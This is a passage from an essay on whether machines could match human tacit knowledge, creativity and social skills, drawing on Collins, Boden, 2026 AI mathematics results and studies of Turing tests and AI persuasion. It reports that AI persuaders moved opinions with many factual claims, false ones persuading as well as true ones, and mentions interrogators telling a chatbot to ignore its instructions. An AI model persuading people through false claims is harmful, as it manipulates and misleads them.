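The barrier to physical skill is therefore an engineering one, as far as anyone knows. Whether M should include bodies that nobody has built depends on whether the inclusion claim is about what machines can do today or what is possible in principle. If it is about today, only existing robots count, so finding a key in a pocket stays in the remainder even if a suitable hand is a year away. If it is about what is possible in principle, M can include any body that physics allows, as long as some machine could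 also control it, because even a perfect robot hand couldn't button a shirt without something to guide it.

Feasibility also requires that people could find out how to build the hand. Human hands prove that such dexterity is possible, but they grow from living cells, and no one knows whether a hand made of metal and plastic could do everything a human hand does. If engineers had to grow a robot's skin and muscles from living tissue, some people would deny that the result was a machine. For them, the human hand is weaker evidence that machines could match it.

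## Can machines acquire knowledge that people cannot put into words?

Most adults can find a key in a pocket by touch, but almost none could write instructions for doing it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was driving, which nobody learns from lessons on the theory of the motor car. Such knowledge is called tacit, whether people can't put it into words or just haven't.

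For the economist David Autor, this explains much of what computers did and didn't take over in the decades that followed. The argument of Autor's *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* runs roughly as follows:

1. To make a computer do a task, a programmer has to write down the rules for doing it.
2. For many tasks that people do easily, nobody can state the rules.
3. So nobody can program a computer to do those tasks.

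Payroll is easy to program because its rules are written down. But nobody can say exactly how they recognise a friend by her walk, so a programmer would have no rules to put into code.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus doubted that experts follow rules. As ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don't Know Know-How* summarises his argument, machines can only follow rules, and no expert can say what the rules of expertise are, if there are any. Dreyfus concluded that machines can't behave as experts do, and became notorious for predicting that no computer would ever beat a chess grandmaster. The sociologist Harry Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, recalls that computers eventually beat grandmasters by searching only a little further ahead than before and estimating the strength of each position. Collins thinks Dreyfus was less wrong than he looks, since the machines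 didn't play as people do. That defends Dreyfus's account of experts but not his conclusion about machines, because they could win without playing that way.

Learning from examples removes the first step of Autor's argument. A programmer can give a neural network thousands of films of people walking, labelled with their names, and let it find the pattern. Autor anticipated this, describing machines that infer the rules that people apply without understanding them. Polanyi's remark is still true of people, but it is no longer a guide to what machines can't do. Dreyfus had already argued that bodily skill is too deep-seated even for machine learning to capture. Programs that learned chess in a day or two by playing millions of games against themselves show that he was wrong about games with fixed rules, but they are weaker evidence about skills that nobody can practise millions of times.

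Some tacit knowledge may be impossible to write down as rules. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) argues that the obstacle is the way the quantities involved keep affecting one another, not the number of rules. A cyclist's lean, steering and speed interact from moment to moment, so a list of separate instructions would always leave something out. Even if this is right, it is a problem only for programmers who write rules by hand. The paper takes its mathematics from work on neural networks, which handle many interacting quantities at once.

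Whether a network then has tacit knowledge depends on the definition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire it as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. On his definition, a system has tacit knowledge of rules if it represents them only implicitly but they causally affect its behaviour. A model could meet that definition for grammar and still lack an experienced nurse's judgment.

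### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins has spent some fifty years studying how scientists pass on what they know. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- Relational tacit knowledge is unsaid but sayable. Someone may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that another person needs to hear it.
- Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body, like the ability to balance on a bicycle. Physicists could in principle write out how balancing works, but a rider couldn't do the calculations in time.
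- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people learn it by living there.

In *New Work on Tacit Knowledge*, Kiesling discusses an extract from the book in which Collins developed these categories. Cycling in traffic requires collective tacit knowledge, because a cyclist has to know who gives way to whom in a particular city and what a driver's glance means.

Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out the first two kinds, so neither is a permanent obstacle to machines. But nobody can spell out the collective kind "as far as we can foresee". A soldier can salute the same way every time, but someone who greeted everybody with the same words and gesture would soon seem to be joking, hostile or mad. The right greeting depends on who the other person is and what happened yesterday, and customs change. People keep up by taking part in society, and Collins argues that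 a machine would have to do so too.

Most skills mix the three kinds of knowledge. A machine can do much of a master baker's work, for example, but how misshapen an acceptable loaf can be depends on the people who buy bread. Someone learning to bake can't easily tell the kinds apart, because all three have to be learned from someone who already has them.

### The laser that nobody could build from the instructions

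Collins had not yet separated the three kinds in his first study, of physicists trying to copy a new gas laser. A Canadian defence laboratory announced the device, called the TEA laser, in 1970. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to (*The TEA Set*, Collins 1974). Nobody he spoke to had succeeded using written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or by exchanging staff with one, and they often failed even after a visit.

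Some lasers failed because one wire was too long. The circuit diagram showed a capacitor connected to the laser's top electrode. Collins explains in Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* that people who had only the diagram naturally put the capacitor, which was heavy and about the size of a car battery, on the bench. The wire up to the electrode was then so long that its inductance, which opposes rapid changes in current, stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser copied the metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, so their lasers could work even if they didn't know why the frame mattered.

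Instructions could also be stricter than necessary. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, got the impression that the shape had to be very precise, and found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Some scientists also withheld information from visitors they saw as competitors, and one claimed to have always told "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

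The study covers only a few laboratories, and Collins didn't claim that nobody could ever build the laser from print alone. The early articles were mainly meant to establish who had built it first. A later one gave scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory still began by telephoning its authors to check the measurements. This part of the builders' knowledge was relational, since "Keep the wire short" is easy to say. In 1971, a machine that had read every article would have been as stuck as the physicists were, but a machine that has read Collins's later explanation might not be.

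Scientists keep inventing new tricks before they have written down the old ones. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) conclude that some relational knowledge will always be missing from the literature. A machine that learned only from text would therefore always be behind at the frontier of research, even if it could eventually learn each trick.

### Do language models have collective knowledge?

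Chatbots can write a suitable greeting for a funeral or a football team, though no programmer gave them rules for either. This looks very much like the kind of knowledge that Collins thought machines couldn't acquire. Collins accepts that neural networks come closer to human socialisation than any earlier AI, but objects that their socialisation comes from the internet, not from a society. A child first learns to speak among a small circle of people who call the same thing by the same name every day, and Collins suggests that the child also learns what truth is this way. A language model starts with everything on the internet, including the lies, and its developers have to correct it afterwards.

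Collins's evidence was that ChatGPT, when asked who he was, listed six books as his. One apparently didn't exist, and two had titles altered from other people's books. A referee objected that a later version didn't repeat the mistake. Collins replied that developers could have added a check against lists of real books without curing the tendency to make things up, and that critics need to know how a problem was solved. This is a fair demand from someone who wants to understand human knowledge. But for the claim that machine capabilities could come to include every human capability, how a problem was solved matters only because it helps predict whether the success will extend to other cases.

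Collins also objects that the newest knowledge exists mostly in conversation. He once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors. They found it professionally written but decided not to pursue it, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal, whose contributors seemed mostly to cite one another. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgments by talking within closed groups that language models can't join. But an author's record and a journal's citations are public, and Collins and Thorne admit that a model might arrive at similar criteria from text. They worry that such a model would then dismiss every radical idea. The physicists ran the same risk, and one of them mentioned the danger of missing "an unknown Einstein".

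Collins and Thorne also tested models directly, using a variation on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original, one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. A contestant picks box A, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat. Switching to box B then raises the chance of winning the car from 1/3 to 2/3. In the new version, the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse, who might well prefer a goat, which gives milk, to a car with no petrol. Staying with box A gives them a 2/3 chance of getting a goat.

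In April 2025, all 20 of the models Collins and Thorne tested recommended switching, and none considered that the survivor might want the goat. All ten people whose answers the researchers accepted did consider this. Collins and Thorne conclude that models seem to become cleverer mainly because people write down the answers to more problems. They expected models to solve this puzzle too within a year or two, once people had discussed it.

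The comparison wasn't quite even. Collins and Thorne first explained the original puzzle and its solution to the human participants, which may have prompted people to look for what was different about the new one. They also discarded four of the 14 human replies, two of them because they gave no reasons (one was simply "yes"). The models probably had the relevant facts, since many novels and survival guides deal with food after a disaster, but they may have failed to apply them. Failing on one wording of the question doesn't mean they would fail on every other.

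Collins and Thorne's explanation also does not easily account for one of their own examples. In an earlier version of the puzzle, the goats left droppings on their way into the boxes, so the contestant could see where they had gone. ChatGPT answered correctly, and they say that how it did so "remains a puzzle". GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, whose rules it had to discover by playing, although only 70.3% on the standard setup. Their claim that language models fail whenever a new kind of question comes up is therefore too strong. The games don't test social understanding, though. A better test of that would use unpublished situations and give people and models the same introduction.

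Collins's career casts doubt on the view that machines can't acquire collective knowledge. He spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists without becoming one, and twice answered questions well enough to pass as a member of the field. He takes this as evidence that people can learn a group's way of thinking largely by talking with its members, without doing its practical work. If so, lacking a body may not prevent a machine from learning it too. Collins and Thorne can now imagine placing a model in such a group and having it learn from the conversation, as Collins did. They think it would still lack the general physics training that members receive before they specialise, but Collins lacked that training too.

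The philosopher Stephen Turner rejects the idea that this knowledge is collective. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013), he argues that Collins's evidence shows only that people learn through social interaction. On this view, each cyclist has their own habits, picked up from dealing with other road users, and there is no additional knowledge that belongs to the city as a whole. A machine would then need enough of the right interaction, which may be hard to arrange but isn't obviously impossible. Collins's more recent position is close to this in practice. In 2024 he suggested bringing a machine up in a family, once it could understand speech and recognise objects well enough.

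### Know-how that leaves no record

If machines can acquire tacit knowledge in principle, the remaining obstacle is getting the data. *More problems of large language models* (2026) sorts the failures of large language models into 13 kinds and traces them mainly to where the models get their information. Much of what people know at work never becomes data a model could train on.

Suppose an experienced nurse walks past a bed and senses that the patient is getting worse. The nurse may be responding to the colour of the patient's skin, or to the patient answering more slowly than that morning, without being able to say which. The hospital's records contain the patient's pulse and blood pressure but not how the patient looked. A model trained only on the records can't learn from a cue that isn't in them, however much computing power it has.

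A camera and microphone could record the missing cues, and the model could learn which ones come before a decline without anyone putting the rule into words. But if the nurse calls a doctor in time and the patient recovers, the recording shows someone who looked ill and then got better. Unless the training data also include the treatment, the model might learn to classify such patients as safe.

The habits of a single workplace raise a different problem, because no large collection of examples exists. In one office, "urgent" may mean today when one manager writes it and this week when another does, and this may change when a manager leaves. A new employee learns such habits in a few weeks by asking colleagues and making mistakes. A machine would have to learn from equally few examples and remember them.

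Machines can acquire unwritten knowledge in several ways, each with its own weakness. The wire in the TEA laser shows how these methods differ.

| Method | How it could help with the laser | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | A camera records the frame that holds the capacitor near the electrode | Nothing marks the frame as important |
| Sensors | An instrument measures the wire's inductance | Someone has to think of measuring it |
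| Practice | A robot tries different layouts until one works | Each attempt takes time and parts |
| Apprenticeship | The machine asks people who have a working laser, and they correct its attempts | They may not know which details matter |

Unlike the other methods, practice can reveal things that no person knows yet. It works best when the machine can tell whether it has succeeded, as with a laser that either works or doesn't. A robot could bake a million loaves alone without learning which ones customers would send back. It needs the customers' reactions to learn that. So even if a machine can acquire collective knowledge, it needs some form of apprenticeship to do so.

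### Laboratory craft

Robots have been running experiments for more than twenty years. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes Adam, a machine King helped build to study yeast genes. Adam stored competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments that could distinguish between them, ran those experiments with laboratory robots and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King calls it the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge this way. Its successor, Eve, tested chemical compounds as possible drugs and used the results of each round to choose the next tests. More recently, the system Coscientist connected language models to laboratory equipment so that they could design and perform chemistry tasks.

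People still do much of the work around such systems. A "self-driving" laboratory chooses and runs its own experiments, but only within a defined area of research. King is otherwise very optimistic, and thinks progress towards automating Nobel-quality discoveries by 2050 is ahead of schedule, but still judges that human scientists are better at adapting, at choosing questions that matter and at "tacit experimental understanding".

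Automated laboratories can remove the need for some tacit knowledge instead of acquiring it. Engineers give them standard equipment and machine-readable instructions, so less depends on a technician's knack. Adam could therefore make discoveries about yeast without being able to get an unreliable instrument working in an unfamiliar laboratory. Its success is consistent with Collins and Thorne's expectation that machines will do well in fields such as molecular biology, where researchers agree so thoroughly on methods that progress mostly takes time and resources.

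Building a TEA laser would be a harder test. Researchers could give a robotic laboratory the parts and articles available in 1971, with no one to consult, and ask it to build one. Its AI model could not have been trained on any text about the short wire or the banister rail. If the laboratory succeeded, it would have learned through practice what the British physicists had to learn from other people.

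## Can machines match human creativity?

In the 1840s the mathematician Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never completed. She thought it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing quotes these remarks as an objection to intelligent machines. If they are true of every possible machine, original work will always be among the human capabilities that machines lack.

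Turing thought Lovelace was right about the evidence available to her but not about what machines could do. The Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough memory and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine, including a creative one if such a machine is possible. Some critics say that a machine can never do anything really new. Turing replied that nobody can be certain their own original work didn't grow out of what they were taught.

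Machines often surprised Turing, though others say a machine can never surprise us. He was surprised because knowing a machine's instructions isn't the same as knowing everything that follows from them. He wrote a short program that answered each sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to predict its next answer from the earlier ones. A short essay from IAI TV, a philosophy website, defines creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. Unpredictable digits aren't creative, because they have no particular value.

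An order can also specify a goal without specifying how to reach it. In 2026 one person spent 54 hours over three days working on mathematics with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. One copy of Claude coordinated the work and wrote briefs for other copies, which worked alone and sent back reports. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* is the transcript of a copy that reached its result by a method its brief hadn't suggested. The coordinator had ordered a result, but it couldn't have specified the one this copy found.

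### Combining, exploring and changing the rules

Creativity is a normal part of human intelligence and not a special gift of a tiny elite, according to Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*. Boden, a cognitive scientist, distinguishes three kinds:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as physicists did when they pictured the atom as a tiny solar system.
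- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted style, as a composer does by writing a new fugue that follows the usual rules.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. In the nineteenth century, mathematicians gave up Euclid's rule about parallel lines and found consistent geometries without it.

Boden argued that AI can model all three types of creativity, but didn't conclude that engineers would ever produce a new Shakespeare. If H contains whatever the best person at each task can do, it includes writing plays as good as Shakespeare's, so lesser machine creativity isn't enough for inclusion. Boden also considered whether computers could "really" be creative to be a philosophical question with no clear answer. The inclusion claim doesn't depend on the answer, because it is only about whether machines could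 reliably produce work as new and as good as people's.

Changing the rules is hard to separate from exploring within them. Someone who tries out different rules for geometry is also exploring, in a larger space of possible geometries. A machine that only searches could therefore make a transformational discovery if it can search among sets of rules as well as within one.

### What machines proved in 2026

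Mathematics is a good test of creativity because a computer can check a proof, whatever anyone thinks of its style. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) describes one such test, First Proof, which used ten research-level problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Experts refereed the answers from four AI systems that were public in May 2026. At least one system gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten, for tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.

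The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI posted in October came from an unreleased model. The company gave the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). In "New Math from OpenAI", Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the model mostly received a single prompt for each problem. So people supplied the problems but gave very little guidance on how to solve them.

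Chen (2026), in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*, reports that OpenAI estimated each result took as much computation as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and warned that results without formal proofs might contain errors. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems it tried.

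Several other results were counterexamples to famous conjectures. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which held that certain polynomial formulas can always be run backwards if they meet a particular condition. Another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, had suggested the problem, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, and several independent mathematicians verified the counterexample.

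Two more followed in December. The invariant subspace problem concerns whether every operation of a certain kind on certain infinite-dimensional spaces keeps some smaller space within itself, as rotating a ball leaves its axis in place. An internal Claude model found an operation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the five-page argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, according to a December post by Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

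Two days later OpenAI posted six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The model constructed exotic spheres, which are continuously but not smoothly equivalent to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. GeekRadar reports that the main result has a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. People had posed the question decades earlier, as with the invariant subspace problem.

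### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year was the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge and Claude announced in November. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The hypothesis implies that the number of primes up to any given size stays very close to a known estimate.

The proof adapts a method that had worked for a simpler version of the problem, as described by Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The older method, due to Stepanov, uses polynomials with repeated zeros. For example, (x − 1)³ is zero three times over at x = 1. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated m times at each of N points, then

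N ≤ D / m

This limits the number of points, and a larger m tightens the limit. But for ordinary whole numbers, nothing obviously corresponds to a repeated zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating a repeated zero with a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). He also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes*, 2026). The work was therefore a partnership, although the machine contributed what Alpöge considers the key step.

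The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean's own checker and four independently written ones accepted it, and people read the relevant definitions to confirm that the theorem was the one Riemann meant. Nobody can yet explain the whole argument, not even Alpöge, whose draft in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages.

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that something is a proof only if people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. By that standard, Claude has helped establish that the Riemann hypothesis is true but hasn't yet given anyone a proof. Giving people a proof in this sense is a different capability from establishing that a result is true, and may well be harder. But machine proofs can be readable. The referees for First Proof also judged the quality of the explanations, and some machine solutions passed.

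### New ideas or a very wide search?

Search clearly contributed to these results. OpenAI's model failed on most of its 4,000 problems, and Claude's 54-hour session included many failed approaches. But trial and error alone can't explain a long proof. If a proof takes 50 steps and each step offers ten plausible moves, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences to try. A system that finds the right one must be good at guessing which moves are promising. Mathematicians also search this way and discard most of what they try.

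King describes an earlier case in which a general-purpose AI system resolved a prominent open problem with a surprising construction that experts had missed. That is creative by any ordinary standard, but it might not be evidence of every kind of creativity. Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that mathematicians arrive at new concepts in several ways, which probably require separate abilities:

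- They study something people already do, as Turing did with the calculations of human clerks.
- They borrow from science. Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai adapted entropy, a quantity from physics, to distinguish abstract systems that no known method could tell apart.
- They need a concept to solve a problem. Évariste Galois explained why only some equations of the fifth degree have solutions of a standard form by associating each equation with a group of permutations.
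- They connect fields that seemed unrelated.

Gangloff observes that AI systems do best when someone has already specified what kind of object to look for, such as a counterexample. Galois needed a new kind of object, because no list of solvable equations could have explained what they had in common. Gangloff conjectures that current systems can only recombine what they have learned. If so, Gangloff argues, such inventions are beyond them in principle, however long they search.

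The counterexamples of 2026 fit this description well. The Riemann hypothesis fits it less well, since it covers infinitely many zeros and no single example could prove it. From what Alpöge has written, the proof seems to extend an old method to a new setting using existing tools. In Boden's terms that is a combination, though a very good one. The archive contains about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and people may find new concepts among them once they understand the archive.

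Gangloff's step from recombination to impossibility is doubtful, however. In Lean, every definition, including that of a group, is a combination of a few basic kinds of expression. A system that can write any Lean definition can therefore write down any concept that Lean can express. The hard part is picking out the useful definitions from endless useless ones. Gangloff replies that scoring definitions by the theorems they lead to would help only after someone had decided what sort of thing to define. But that decision is also a choice among possibilities, and Gangloff gives no reason why a machine could never make it well.

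### Choosing the problem

People had chosen the problem in nearly all these cases, so the results are little evidence of whether machines can ask good questions. Tao considers theory building separate from problem solving and at least as important. He also argues that a proof is only the start of the work, because other mathematicians then have to absorb the result and eventually give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", connected to the rest of the subject. He thinks this stage is the most valuable and the hardest to speed up with AI, because it depends on broad agreement among people.

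There is a little evidence that machines can recognise an unexpected result worth pursuing. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result about the zeta function in the attempt. Claude offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a number theorist check it. This took some judgement, though much less than Riemann needed to pose the hypothesis.

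In *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) wants people to decide which mathematical questions and answers matter. Yates could be right even if machines had excellent judgement, because who should decide is a different question from who can choose well.

One could test the ability to pose good problems by asking mathematicians and models to propose new ones in the same field, having experts rank the proposals without knowing their source, and checking ten years later which ones had led to useful work. The delay makes training difficult as well as testing. A model can get feedback on a proof within hours, but the value of a good question may not be clear for decades.

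Few people build theories either. Turing compared minds to piles of nuclear fuel. In a small pile, the disturbance caused by a stray neutron soon dies away, but in a large enough pile it keeps growing. He thought most human minds were like the small pile and produced less than one new idea for each idea they received, while a few could turn one idea into a whole theory. A machine without this ability could therefore match most people, and perhaps most mathematicians, but not the best theorists.

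### Judging stories and poems

No program can check a sonnet the way Lean checks a proof, so people have to judge it, and their verdicts depend on who they are. Boden, in *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, expected AI to have more trouble evaluating new ideas than generating them. A model can write a thousand poems in an afternoon, but to match a good poet it would also have to recognize the few worth keeping.

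Casual readers already have trouble telling AI poems from human ones. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Porter and Machery mixed poems by ten famous poets with poems ChatGPT had written in their styles. Non-expert readers correctly identified the author as human or AI 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher for qualities such as rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suggest that the AI poems were simpler and so easier to understand. If so, the ratings partly measured how easy the poems were to follow on a quick reading.

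Experts can be harder to please. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon had graduate-trained creative writers and three leading AI models imitate 50 award-winning authors in passages of up to 450 words. 159 expert and lay readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were by AI. The table gives the experts' preferences as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no preference, a ratio below 1 means they preferred the human writers, and a ratio above 1 means they preferred the AI.

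| How the researchers prepared the AI | Faithfulness to the author's style | Quality of writing |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in a prompt | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Further training on the author's complete works | 8.16 | 1.87 |

The same experts who disliked AI writing came to prefer it once ChatGPT had been trained on the right books. A judgment about what AI can write may therefore apply only to one way of using it. What belongs in M depends on the better result.

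The study covers a narrow skill, though. The passages were short, so nobody had to sustain a plot over a whole novel. Both the people and the machines were imitating, which is exploratory creativity within a style someone else had invented. Writing a page in a great novelist's style as well as a trained imitator does takes far less than the novelist's full ability. The results don't show whether a machine could invent a style that later writers would want to imitate.

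### Do machines all write the same thing?

AI stories may be good individually but much alike as a group. In *We're Different, We're the Same* (2025), Wenger and Kenett gave people and a range of language models standard creativity tests, such as thinking of unusual uses for an everyday object. The models' answers were much more alike than people's, even when the models came from different companies.

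People who use AI can also produce less varied work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers of very short stories access to AI-generated ideas. Readers judged their stories to be more creative on average, especially those by less creative writers. But their stories were also more similar to one another than stories written without AI.

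Variety matters because people remember a culture's best works and forget most of the others, and a higher average quality doesn't guarantee a better best work. Suppose 1,000 AI stories have an average quality of 60 with a standard deviation of 5, while 1,000 human stories average 55 with a standard deviation of 10. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of 1,000 will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, which is about 76 for the AI stories and 87 for the human ones. These numbers are invented only to illustrate this, and the studies measured similarity of content, not the spread of quality.

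A population of writers can produce a varied body of work, so that ability belongs in H if H includes what people do together. Whether machines can match it depends on how people set them up. A thousand copies of one model with the same prompt will tend to produce similar work. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, training the same model on different authors made it write in different styles. But those differences came from human authors, and it is less clear how much variety machines could produce on their own.

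### Does art need a life behind it?

Many people believe that a machine can't make real art because it has never been in love, lost a parent or feared death. If they mean that a writer needs such experiences to write well, blind comparisons are relevant evidence, because the lack of experience should show in the work. Human writers often describe things they haven't experienced. Stephen Crane hadn't seen a battle when he wrote *The Red Badge of Courage*, a novel about a frightened soldier in the American Civil War. But Crane did know what fear felt like, whereas a language model has only other people's descriptions of it.

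We don't yet know how far those descriptions can take a machine. They cover far more lives than any one writer could live, but they leave out whatever nobody has yet put into words. Part of what great writers do is find words for such things. A machine that only rearranged existing descriptions would fail at this, even if it could write a convincing love poem. The studies of short imitations don't test whether machines have this ability.

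Alternatively, the claim might be that something counts as art only if somebody meant something by it. Suppose a person and a machine write exactly the same poem about a dead father. On this view, only the person's poem could be art. Improving the machine's writing wouldn't change that, since the poems are already identical. The difference lies in who made the poem and why, so it doesn't show that the person can write better. People may still care a great deal about it, just as they care whether a painting is a forgery.

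Some artistic tasks require the author to have lived a particular life. A machine can write a convincing memoir of a childhood in Naples, but it can't write a true memoir of its own childhood there, because it didn't have one. A novelist who grew up in Oslo can't do this either, though the novelist and the machine could both have all the writing skill the book requires.

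## Which social capabilities can be matched, and which require being human?

A few social tasks seem to require being human, whatever skills a machine has, much as only you can write a memoir of your childhood. A machine might find the right words for a grieving friend who still wants to hear them from a person. Researchers have tested several social skills quite thoroughly, including conversation with strangers, persuasion and written comfort, but they have barely tested others, such as leading a group or earning trust over many years.

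### Passing for a person

A machine has now passed Turing's test in its original form, in which an interrogator types to a person and a machine at the same time, then picks the one they think is human. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games of up to five minutes, played by 126 students and 158 people recruited online. A machine that interrogators couldn't tell from a person would win about half its games.

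| Machine | How often interrogators picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 took on the persona of a shy young person who used slang and knew a lot about internet culture, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times in four. This suggests that they were looking for the wrong signs. They mostly made small talk, and the reasons they gave most often were about style, such as a typing error. The few who said something bizarre, or told the other party to ignore its instructions, were the most accurate.

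A trained interrogator with an hour might therefore do much better. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the five minutes and the 70% figure people often associate with the test come from a prediction Turing made about the year 2000, not from the test itself.

Machines were easier to detect by voice. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people who listened to spoken dialogues correctly judged whether a speaker was human in about 73% of them. Nine AI models did worse on the same dialogues, averaging 45%, with the best at 63%. Newer models may do better, both as speakers and as judges.

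A machine that passes for a human stranger in a five-minute test has shown only part of what conversation involves. The test can't measure whether the machine would remember what you said last spring or notice when you avoid a subject, as an old friend does.

### Changing people's minds

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can ask people their opinions before and after a conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a series of experiments that did this with 6,923 people, mostly on British political issues. Participants didn't know whether they were typing to an AI or a person. The human persuaders included world championship debaters, who researched the issues in advance, practised for hours and competed for £1,000 bonuses.

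The AI won, and some debaters then practised against it with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at key moments. The researchers also tested an AI that had to write as briefly and slowly as the debaters. The table compares how far each group moved opinions on a 100-point scale.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the unrestricted AI |
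|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 points smaller |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.1 points smaller |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 4.2 points smaller |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | n/a |

When restricted to human speed and length, the AI only tied with the coached debaters, so its advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the groups, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

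An AI that out-persuades people through volume still supports the claim that machine capabilities could come to include every human capability. No individual human persuader in these experiments did better than the AI, though Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might.

The AI also beat professional fundraisers at raising money. A firm that had raised money for Save the Children supplied 18 canvassers, who tried to get participants to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

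Most of these effects had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

AI's success at persuading people is little evidence that it can read them well. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to never added more than one percentage point to its persuasive effect. Telling it to use facts and evidence helped more.

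Getting people to act may take different skills from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments. In the second, talking to an AI made people on average 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, and the most effective strategy made them 23.7 points more likely. But the strategies that changed opinions most weren't the ones that won the most signatures. The experiments had no human persuaders, so they don't show whether people would have done better.

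### Comforting someone

*Tool or Companion?* explains that empathy can mean understanding what another person feels, sharing the feeling, or wanting to help because of it. A written reply can express all three even if its author has none of them.

People often rate AI's replies above human ones. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They found the AI more compassionate than trained crisis responders, and still rated it above human writers when they knew who had written each reply. But they were judging replies to somebody else, and a kind message may feel different when it is about your own life.

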